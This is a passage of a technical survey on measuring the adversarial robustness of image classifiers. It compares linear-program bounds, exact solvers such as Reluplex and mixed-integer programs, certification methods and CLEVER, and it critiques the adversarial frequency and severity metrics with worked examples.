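Leaving out constraints can never increase the minimum distance, so a solution to the reduced program that satisfies every constraint also solves the full program. The loop must end because there are finitely many inequalities to add. If the loop starts with only the equalities, the first solution is the original input, at distance zero, which violates the condition on the new label. The implementation by Liu and colleagues includes that condition from the start.

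On an MNIST network, this procedure took about 1.5 seconds per image, while solving the full program took more than two minutes. This makes it at least 80 times faster, although Bastani and colleagues describe the speed-up only as an order of magnitude. Their L-BFGS baseline also took about 1.5 seconds. For a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, the linear program took 10 to 15 seconds per image on an eight-core processor. One reviewer doubted that the method could scale to ImageNet.

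A small change to the example shows the loop at work. Replace the lead with $\mathrm{relu}(x) + 1 - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1)$, which has the same values as before for every $x \ge 0$. Once the program includes the condition on the label, it again returns −1. But the first ReLU was on at 0.5, and at −1 its input is negative. The program adds the constraint $x' \ge 0$, and now no solution exists, because the lead is at least 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The true distance is still 1.167. Croce and Hein mention this possibility, which arises whenever the decision boundary doesn't cross the region. Liu and colleagues' implementation then returns "unknown". (DeepFool fails here as well. It steps to −1, where the label is unchanged and the gradient is zero, so it can't compute another step.)

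With two classes, if the reduced program includes the condition on the new label but no ReLU inequalities, its solution is the distance formula for a linear classifier with the local gradient as weights, which is also the first step of ℓ∞ DeepFool. Adding inequalities can't reduce the distance. So if DeepFool changes the label in a single step, the linear program can't return a smaller distance than that step, ignoring the factor of 1.02. The linear program can do better when DeepFool needs several steps, because together those steps may move the input farther than necessary.

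### One target label and a score margin

Computing the smallest distance over all labels would take nine linear programs per image on MNIST or CIFAR-10. To save time, Bastani and colleagues solve only one, with the second-highest-scoring class as the target.

This shortcut can overestimate the distance. The three-class toy classifier from the section on pointwise robustness has the scores $3x_1 + x_2$ for A, $x_1 + 2x_2$ for B and $-2x_1 + 4x_2$ for C. At $(0.5, 0.6)$ the label is A and the runner-up is B, but the nearest change of label is to C, at an ℓ∞ distance of $0.7/8$, or 0.0875. The linear program requires B to score at least as high as every other class. This rules out the nearest point where A and B tie, at a distance of 0.133, because C scores higher than both there. The closest point that satisfies the constraints is $(0, 0)$, where all three classes tie, so the program returns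 0.6, almost seven times the true distance.

The score margin that Bastani and colleagues use as a guard against rounding changes the inequalities for the new label to

$$f_\ell(x') \ge f_k(x') + \alpha, \qquad \alpha = 3.0.$$

The constraints remain linear with the margin added, so the solver needs no other changes. The margin is meant for fine-tuning, which adds the adversarial images to the training data and trains the network further. Like κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack, the margin inflates an estimate of ρ. In the first one-dimensional example, a margin of 3 requires $x' + 1 \le -3$, which raises the result from 1.5 to 4.5. The effect on a real network depends on how steeply its scores change near the boundary.

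### Why the result is an upper bound

Every solution of the restricted program is an input to which the real network gives the new label, or at least a tie. The restriction only removes candidates from the search, so the smallest distance among those that remain can't be less than the smallest distance among all of them, and $\hat\rho \ge \rho$. Bastani and colleagues call this a convex restriction. A convex relaxation would enlarge the set of candidates and so give a lower bound.

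An upper bound can disprove robustness but can't prove it. Liu and colleagues overlook this when they classify the method as sound, meaning that a network has the property whenever the method reports that it does. Their implementation reports robustness within ε if the linear program's distance is at least ε. In the first one-dimensional example, that distance is 1.5, so for ε = 1.3 the implementation would report that the label can't change, although it changes at 1.167.

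The bound can be loose because the search stays inside the region or because it aims at one target label. The one-dimensional example has only one other label, so its whole error comes from staying inside the region. The three-class classifier is linear everywhere, so its whole error comes from aiming at B. Trying every label requires solving more linear programs and removes only the error from the choice of target.

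As with the distance formula, the answer is exact if running the program for every label gives a distance no larger than the distance from $x$ to the region's nearest edge. When this test fails, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* still obtains a lower bound from the region. In the one-dimensional example, the nearest edge is at 1, so the label can't change within 0.5 of $x$, and ρ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

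### How much the region leaves out

Bastani and colleagues justify the restriction with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples exist because networks are close to linear. One reviewer objected that a network can be approximately linear over a much larger region than the one where it is exactly linear, and another that smaller perturbations could lie outside the exactly linear region.

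The linear regions are indeed small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the Euclidean distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest region boundary in fully connected MNIST networks. The average distance multiplied by the number of neurons stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 throughout training. For a network with 200 neurons, this gives an average distance between 0.002 and 0.0075. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found for a small MNIST network were much farther away, at about 1.6. The test for exactness will therefore rarely succeed on networks like these.

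But the nearest bend lies in only one direction, and an MNIST image has 784 values to adjust, so a perturbation can be much larger if it avoids the directions that switch a ReLU. This may be why the linear program works as well as it does. On Bastani and colleagues' MNIST network, it found several times as many adversarial examples within 20 grey levels as the L-BFGS attack. Some ReLUs also can't switch at all under small perturbations, so fixing them in the linear program excludes no small perturbations. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) proved that a significant fraction of the units in networks trained to be robust are of this kind.

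### Searching more than one region

A third reviewer argued that always choosing the ReLU states at $x$ biases the estimate, and asked about choosing them at random. Croce and Hein later used a similar idea in an attack. It solves the restricted problem, in ℓ2, for the region around $x$ and then for regions around random points near the best adversarial examples found so far, up to about 1,500 regions in total. They chose random points because the solution in one region usually lies where many ReLUs are about to switch at once, so there are too many neighbouring regions to try.

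The attack found the smallest perturbation for all 50 test images on two MNIST networks, which had 50 and 65 hidden units and were small enough to solve exactly. DeepFool's perturbations were on average 12% too long on one network and 14% on the other, and about 60% too long in the worst cases. The region around $x$ contained the best solution for only some images.

The random search doesn't guarantee the exact distance. In the first one-dimensional example, it would start from the adversarial example at −1 and sample only points within 1.5 of it. These extend no further than 0.5, so the search would never reach the region that starts at 1. On a larger MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on adversarial examples, the Carlini–Wagner attack had found perturbations more than 5% smaller than the search's for 79 images. Croce and Hein restarted the search six times from its own best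 results. Its results kept improving, but it found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack for only 24 of the 79 images.

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended the search to convolutional networks with up to 2.8 million neurons. They replaced the general-purpose solver with a fast approximate one that runs on a graphics card and never stores the full list of constraints. Although each attack checked only 400 or 500 regions, it usually did at least as well as the best of three established attacks, including DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The established attacks overestimated ℓ2 robustness most clearly, sometimes by a large margin, on networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations and on provably robust networks.

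## Exact distances and guaranteed lower bounds

Attacks give only upper bounds on ρ, as does the linear program of Bastani and colleagues. Finding ρ itself also takes a proof that no input closer than the one found has a different label, even in linear regions that no attack searches. Solvers can produce such proofs for small networks. For larger ones, they often give only a lower bound, a distance within which the label provably can't change.

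### Searching over ReLU states

An exact solver has to allow for every combination of ReLU states without trying them one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) does this by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The solver stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first doesn't require them to match. It then repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits, or a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and corrects it. If the corrections don't produce an answer, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off. It abandons a case as soon as the constraints contradict each other.

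In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with every ReLU, but in practice the search can skip many of them. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle.

Reluplex answers a yes-or-no question: does any input within distance δ of $x$ have a different label? The one-dimensional classifier from the previous section shows how the cases work. Its lead is

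$$L(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x + 10) - 9 - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1),$$

and the input is 0.5. For δ = 1.3, $x'$ lies between −0.8 and 1.8. The first ReLU is on throughout this range, so only the second needs a split. If it is off, the lead is $x' + 1$, which never falls below 0.2. If it is on, the lead is $5 - 3x'$, which reaches zero at 5/3, inside the range. The answer for δ = 1.3 is therefore yes. For δ = 1.1 the lead stays positive in both cases, and the answer is no. A binary search between the two values closes in on the true distance, 1.167.

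### Mixed-integer programs

The same search can run inside a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input $z$ and output $v$, and that $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. One extra variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, turns the either-or condition into linear constraints:

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le u\,a, \qquad v \le z - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

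If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $v$ to be 0, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $v$ to equal $z$, and the first then requires $z \ge 0$. So $a$ indicates whether the ReLU is on. In the example with δ = 1.3, the second ReLU has $l = -1.8$ and $u = 0.8$, so the last two constraints become $v \le 0.8a$ and $v \le z + 1.8(1-a)$. The first ReLU has an input between 9.2 and 11.8, so it is always on and needs no such variable.

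This is the big-M encoding, named after the large constant $M$ that can stand in for both $-l$ and $u$. Tight limits make solving much faster. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake replaced the two limits of each unit with the larger of them, and the mean time per MNIST image rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour. Their solver first computes rough limits quickly, then refines them only for units that might still switch.

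The number of ReLUs that might switch predicts the solving time better than network size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs. In the first, an average of 121 could switch within ε = 0.1, and an image took 3.5 seconds. In the second, 546 could switch, and an image took 136 seconds. The largest network they tried, for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 ReLUs, of which fewer than 2,000 could switch within 8/255. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. However, that network misclassified 73% of the test images even without an attack, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on an accurate classifier of that size.

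### How far attacks were from the exact distance

Exact solvers made it possible to measure an attack's error directly. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, which reached 97% accuracy, and a second version trained on adversarial examples. They ran 90 searches per network and norm, aiming each of ten test images at the nine other labels. Each search started from the result of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and Reluplex then narrowed the minimum distance to within 0.001 unless it timed out. The table covers only the searches that finished.

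| Network and norm | Finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Apart from the third row, which is based on six searches, the attack's average error was modest, similar to the 12% to 14% by which DeepFool missed the optimum in Croce and Hein's test. In many cases, though, the true distance was 30% or 40% below the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues found that if the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for other targets too, because gradient descent started in the wrong direction. Random starting steps didn't help much, but a small step towards the exact solution was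 enough for gradient descent to find it.

The unfinished searches may also bias the ℓ∞ comparison for the ordinary network. The attack's mean distance over all 90 searches was 0.063, about 50% larger than over the 38 that finished, so the solver mostly finished the easier cases.

The exact distances also showed that adversarial training made the network more robust on average, not just resistant to known attacks. Across the 35 searches that finished for both networks, it raised the mean ℓ∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165. In seven of the 35, however, the distance fell, by 12.8% on average.

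Tjeng and colleagues tested a fixed-budget attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), on a larger scale. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and moves the image back whenever it is no longer within ε of the original. They ran it on four networks of the 4,804-ReLU design, each trained to resist a different ε, and also solved every image in the MNIST test set exactly. The last column excludes images that the network misclassified before any attack.

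| ε | Test error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable, correctly classified images that PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD failed to find existing adversarial examples for almost 10% of the test set. Most of these images had a true distance only slightly below ε. Only a small part of the allowed range around such an image contains adversarial examples, so a random starting point is less likely to lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many distances as possible just below ε, which would make it look robust when tested with PGD.

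### Lower bounds by relaxation

A proof can replace the exact set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger set containing it that is easier to compute. If the label is the same throughout the larger set, it is also the same throughout the exact one. The simplest relaxation of this kind uses intervals. It starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a lower and upper bound on the value of each unit.

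In the one-dimensional example, let $x'$ be within $r$ of 0.5, with $r$ at least 0.5. The output of the first ReLU is at least $10.5 - r$, and the output of the second is at most $r - 0.5$. The lead is therefore at least

$$(10.5 - r) - 9 - 4(r - 0.5) = 3.5 - 5r,$$

which is positive for every $r$ below 0.7. Interval bounds thus certify a radius of 0.7, while the true distance is 1.167 and the linear program's upper bound is 1.5. The loss comes from combining two worst cases that can't occur together. The first ReLU has its lowest output at the left end of the range, and the second has its highest output at the right end.

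A tighter relaxation keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. If the variable $a$ in the big-M encoding may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow every pair $(z, v)$ in the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The problem is now an ordinary linear program, and its upper limit on the output is

$$v \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

This line is exact at both ends of the range. In the example, the lowest lead happens to lie at one end, so the relaxation certifies the full 1.167. With many inputs and layers, the triangles contain combinations that the network can't produce, and the bound is smaller than the exact distance.

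When a relaxation fails to prove a label, a solver can split on one ReLU and bound the two cases separately, which gives tighter bounds. For instance, interval bounds fail at $r = 1.1$. Once the state of the second ReLU is fixed, the lead is linear in each case, with minimum values of 0.4 and 0.2, so the proof succeeds. Repeated splitting is called branch and bound. It is a complete method because it always reaches an answer given enough time. A single relaxation is incomplete, because a failure to certify may mean only that the bound was too loose.

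Certified lower bounds can be very loose on ordinary networks. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances for 100 images on small MNIST networks that had not been trained to be robust. The best certified ℓ∞ lower bound was on average less than half the true distance, and the gap grew with depth. For this reason, most work on certification also changes the training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe current methods as combining two losses, one computed on adversarial examples and one on interval bounds. The second loss pushes the network towards weights that make the bounds tight.

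Most certificates concern one fixed ε. Repeating the proof for an image at several values of ε can give a lower bound on that image's ρ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) does this on a grid from 0 to 16/255 and uses the largest value at which the proof succeeds as the bound.

### Lipschitz constants and randomised smoothing

A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its value never changes by more than $K$ times the distance moved. If $K_j$ is such a constant for the predicted class's lead over class $j$, that lead can't reach zero within a distance of the lead divided by $K_j$. The smallest of these ratios over all rival classes is therefore a lower bound on ρ, guaranteed for every input within that radius. The formula is the same as the distance formula for a linear classifier, with $K_j$ replacing the dual norm of the weights. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026)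 notes that once the constant is known, computing a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once. Standard layers other than attention all have a Lipschitz constant, but it is often too large to be useful. In the one-dimensional example, the steepest slope is 3, which certifies a radius of 1.5/3 = 0.5. Adding up the largest slopes of the two ReLU terms, 1 and 4, is easier but gives a constant of 5 and a radius of only 0.3. Designers therefore build networks with small, known constants. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled this approach to models with billions of parameters and improved on the earlier certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

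| Method | Result for the one-dimensional example | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, summed over the ReLU terms | 0.3 | lower bound |
| Lipschitz constant, steepest actual slope | 0.5 | lower bound |
| Interval bounds | 0.7 | lower bound |
| Triangle relaxation | 1.167 | lower bound, exact here |
| Search over ReLU states | 1.167 | exact |
| Linear program in one region | 1.5 | upper bound |

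Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a new one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under the noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

changes the smoothed classifier's label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower confidence limit from samples and abstains if the limit is below 1/2. With σ = 0.25, a limit of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 10,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.9993, and the radius can't exceed 0.80. The guarantee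 is statistical, since each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so $R$ is not a lower bound on ρ for the original network. The method works on large images, however. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), a hybrid design that also uses smoothing noise, reached a certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5.

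### CLEVER and the objection to it

For networks too large to certify, Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the Lipschitz constant from samples. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), uses the constant within a ball around $x$, which equals the largest gradient norm there. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient of the score difference at each point, and keep the largest norm in each batch. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, restricts the distribution of such maxima to three families. Weng and colleagues fit the family with a finite upper limit, the reverse Weibull, and use that limit as their estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the lead divided by this estimate, or the radius of the ball if that is smaller.

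The score needs only gradients, so it works on ImageNet networks. But random points can miss a steep part of the function if it is very narrow. Suppose that, in one dimension, the lead drops below zero over a stretch $10^{-7}$ wide, inside an interval of length 10. The expected number of hits among 512,000 samples is about 0.005, so the estimate would almost certainly miss the slope that takes the lead below zero.

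Goodfellow made this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding every pixel to one of 255 levels. The output is constant on each step, so the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point and CLEVER returns its maximum score, though the network is about as easy to fool as before. This is gradient masking, in which methods that rely on a model's gradients fail to detect its weakness. CLEVER's theory excludes a true staircase, which has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. The function then meets the theory's condition, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. He added that rounding inside a computer can also reduce a gradient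 to zero, with no warning to the user.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works. It uses the network's class scores instead of softmax probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. For a staircase function or a similar layer, the designer can compute gradients as if the layer left its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. With the runner-up class as the target, the two defences tested no longer raised the mean ℓ2 CLEVER score, which was 0.142 without any defence, 0.102 when the input was reduced to 3 bits per colour, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

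The reply deals with staircases that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already allowed that such a designer could remove the layer. His concern about failures that nobody notices remains. CLEVER can help to compare networks, but it can't certify their robustness, since some scores in the first experiments were larger than the distance at which an attack succeeded. For the ImageNet network Inception-v3, this happened in ℓ2 on 25% of the images with the least likely class as the target, and on 15% with the runner-up. Weng and colleagues call the differences there fairly small. On an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, however, the mean score for the least likely class was 3.31, while the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded at a mean distance of 2.35.

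### Current limits and the gap to attacked accuracy

An annual competition tests how large a network today's solvers can handle. Each tool receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a time limit, and has to find a proof or a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. The 2026 tasks still include the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs. They also include CIFAR-100 networks with up to 19 convolutional layers, and vision transformers with two or three layers at ε = 1/255. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change.

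The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear relaxations on a graphics card, tunes them by gradient ascent and combines them with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which its makers say they had AI write, came second with 3,108. A proof also depends on correct software. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for the tool in fourth place.

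Even on networks trained for certification, a solver can leave some images unresolved. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, on which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. On the hardest, a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it certified 60.28% of the images and left 14.33% unresolved. The robust accuracy $R(2/255)$, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%.

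An attack lowers the upper end of this range. Melis and colleagues measured both ends on pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. One network in each pair had only adversarial training, and the other also had training on interval bounds. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
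|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | with interval bounds | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | with interval bounds | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | with interval bounds | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
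| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | with interval bounds | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros are rough estimates, because Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images for each network and certified none within 1,000 seconds per image. That would not be surprising even if a solver could certify a fifth of the test set. For the networks trained with interval bounds, the certified and attacked accuracies differ by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points, so the true robust accuracy is known quite precisely. However, this training lowers accuracy without an attack, by almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

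The best certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison for that setting is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have accuracies under attack of 27% to 64% at the same ε. The highest is about 24 points above SortNet's, but without certificates for those models, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from real robustness and how much from adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

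## Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

Attacks and solvers measure or bound the distance from a single input to the nearest change of label. Describing a whole classifier requires combining the distances of many inputs, and Bastani and colleagues proposed two statistics for this. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that lie close to a change of label, and adversarial severity is the average distance for those inputs.

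### Definitions and estimators

Both statistics depend on a threshold ε. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ has a pointwise robustness of at most ε:

$$\phi(f, \varepsilon) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\rho(f, x) \le \varepsilon\big].$$

The adversarial severity is the mean pointwise robustness of the inputs that the frequency counts:

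$$\mu(f, \varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\rho(f, x) \,\big|\, \rho(f, x) \le \varepsilon\big].$$

In practice one estimates both from a sample $X$ of independent inputs, normally the test set:

$$\hat\phi(f, \varepsilon, X) = \frac{|\{x \in X : \rho(f, x) \le \varepsilon\}|}{|X|}, \qquad \hat\mu(f, \varepsilon, X) = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} \rho(f, x)\, \mathbb{I}[\rho(f, x) \le \varepsilon]}{|\{x \in X : \rho(f, x) \le \varepsilon\}|}.$$

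The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If no input in the sample has a distance of ε or less, the severity is 0/0, which is undefined. The severity also uses fewer inputs than the frequency. With 10,000 test images and a frequency of 1%, only 100 images contribute to it.

A higher frequency is worse, but despite the name, a smaller severity value is also worse, because the nearest label changes are closer. Bastani and colleagues confusingly use "high" and "low" severity to describe how bad the severity is, not the size of the number. In their description, a network with high frequency but low severity has adversarial examples that mostly lie about ε away, so its μ is close to ε, its maximum. A network with low frequency but high severity is usually robust but occasionally fails badly, and its μ is small. Serban and colleagues and Wang and colleagues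 repeat this wording in their surveys.

The threshold ε is the largest change that doesn't affect how a person judges the image. Bastani and colleagues set it at 20 grey levels out of 255 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argue that robustness beyond ε doesn't matter, so severity excludes inputs where the classifier is robust within ε. They usually consider frequency more important than severity because a network with a low frequency is robust on most inputs. But an input counts equally toward frequency whether its distance is 1 grey level or 19, so they use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

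### How severity can get worse when robustness improves

Suppose a test set has five inputs with distances 4, 12, 18, 26 and 40, and ε is 20. Three of the five distances are at most ε, so the adversarial frequency is 60%. The adversarial severity is the mean of those three distances, which is about 11.3.

Suppose that further training raises the second distance from 12 to 22 and the third from 18 to 24, and leaves the others unchanged. The frequency falls to 20%, which is an improvement. The severity falls to 4, which looks like a deterioration even though no input has become less robust. It falls because the average no longer includes the two inputs that improved, only the most vulnerable one.

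Something similar may have happened in Bastani and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning an MNIST network on adversarial examples lowered its estimated frequency from 7.15% to 5.03% and its severity from 12.4 to 11.7 grey levels. The smaller severity is not evidence that any images moved closer to a label change, though some may have.

A reviewer of Bastani and colleagues' paper pointed out before publication that averaging only over inputs within ε could make a more robust network look less robust, and proposed using $\mathbb{E}[\rho\,\mathbb{I}(\rho \le \varepsilon)]$ instead. This divides the sum of the distances that are at most ε by the total number of inputs. It doesn't solve the problem, because every input beyond the threshold counts as zero, as if it were on the decision boundary. In the example, the proposed measure falls from 34/5 = 6.8 to 4/5 = 0.8. A classifier with no adversarial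 examples within ε and one with every input on the boundary would both score zero.

### How severity depends on frequency

Bastani and colleagues' paper doesn't relate the two statistics by a formula, but one follows from the definitions. Leave out $f$ from the notation, and write a distance ρ as the length of the interval of values $t$ below it. For the inputs within the threshold, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,\mathbb{I}(\rho \le \varepsilon)\big] = \int_0^\varepsilon \Pr[t < \rho \le \varepsilon]\, dt = \int_0^\varepsilon \big(\phi(\varepsilon) - \phi(t)\big)\, dt.$$

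The left-hand side equals $\phi(\varepsilon)\,\mu(\varepsilon)$, so dividing by $\phi(\varepsilon)$ gives

$$\mu(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon - \frac{1}{\phi(\varepsilon)} \int_0^\varepsilon \phi(t)\, dt.$$

In the example, φ is 0 up to $t = 4$, then 0.2 up to 12, 0.4 up to 18 and 0.6 up to 20. The integral is 1.6 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 5.2, and the severity is 20 − 5.2/0.6, or 11.3 as before.

The frequencies at all thresholds up to ε therefore determine the severity. Severity can mislead because the formula contains φ only as the ratio $\phi(t)/\phi(\varepsilon)$, so the severity depends on how the vulnerable inputs are spread between 0 and ε, not on how many there are. A defence that halved the frequency at every threshold would leave the severity unchanged.

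### The capped mean distance

A statistic that avoids the problem counts every input but treats any distance above ε as ε. This is the capped mean distance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho, \varepsilon)\big] = \phi\mu + (1 - \phi)\varepsilon = \varepsilon - \int_0^\varepsilon \phi(t)\, dt.$$

The middle expression splits the inputs into those within the threshold, whose mean distance is μ, and the rest, which each count as ε. Substituting the formula for μ gives the last expression. In the example, the capped mean distance rises from 14.8 to 16.8. It can't fall unless some input's distance falls, so it doesn't penalise inputs for moving past ε, and it still follows Bastani and colleagues' principle that robustness beyond ε doesn't matter.

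The table shows how six summaries respond to the same improvement.

| Summary | Before | After | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial frequency | 60% | 20% | smaller |
| Adversarial severity | 11.3 | 4 | larger |
| Reviewer's alternative | 6.8 | 0.8 | larger |
| Capped mean distance | 14.8 | 16.8 | larger |
| Plain mean distance | 20 | 23.2 | larger |
| Median distance | 18 | 24 | larger |

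Only the severity and the reviewer's alternative move in the wrong direction.

The capped mean distance, which can be written as $\varepsilon - \phi(\varepsilon - \mu)$, also shows when severities can be compared fairly. If two classifiers have the same frequency, the one with the larger μ also has the larger capped mean distance, so severity ranks them correctly. If their frequencies differ, the one with the larger μ may have the larger or the smaller capped mean distance. This supports Bastani and colleagues' recommendation to use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies, but it doesn't support treating severity as a second, independent score.

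For their fine-tuned MNIST network, the capped mean distance rises from 19.46 to 19.58 grey levels, so by this measure the network became slightly more robust, despite its smaller severity. The change looks small because almost 95% of the images were already assigned the capped distance of 20. When few inputs are vulnerable, the shortfall from the cap, $\phi(\varepsilon - \mu)$, is easier to read. Here it fell by 23%, from 0.54 to 0.42.

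### Estimates from an attack

For a deep network, the estimators usually have to replace ρ with $\hat\rho$, the distance that an attack finds. Bastani and colleagues note that since $\hat\rho$ is never smaller than ρ, the estimated frequency on a given test set can't be higher than the true one. The estimated capped mean distance likewise can't be lower than the true one. Both errors make the classifier look more robust than it is.

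The measured severity can be too high or too low. If an attack returns 6 instead of 4 for the first input in the example, the severity rises from 11.3 to 12. If it returns 21 instead of 18 for the third, that input is no longer counted and the severity falls to 8. A stronger attack can therefore raise or lower the measured severity of the same network.

Attacks that use a fixed ε can't be used to measure adversarial severity. All the adversarial examples that the fast gradient sign method finds have an ℓ∞ size of ε, so their mean size is also ε, as Bastani and colleagues mention in a footnote. This is a limitation of the attacks, though *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2018) presents it as a weakness of the severity metric. Finding a distance for each input requires either a minimum-norm attack or a search over ε for every image, but a single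 run at one ε is enough to estimate the adversarial frequency at that ε.

### Frequency and robust accuracy

Bastani and colleagues write that adversarial frequency corresponds to the accuracy that earlier papers reported on adversarial examples. It is closer to one minus that accuracy, and the two differ in how they count mistakes that the classifier makes without any attack.

An input can fail to count towards robust accuracy, $R(\varepsilon)$, because the classifier is wrong from the start, or because a perturbation of size at most ε changes a correct label. Frequency counts inputs whose label can change, whether the original label was right or wrong. The difference is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and keeps getting wrong in the same way throughout the allowed range:

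$$1 - R(\varepsilon) = \phi(\varepsilon) + \Pr\big[x \text{ is misclassified and } \rho(f, x) > \varepsilon\big].$$

(An input whose distance is exactly ε can be an exception if its label changes only just beyond ε.)

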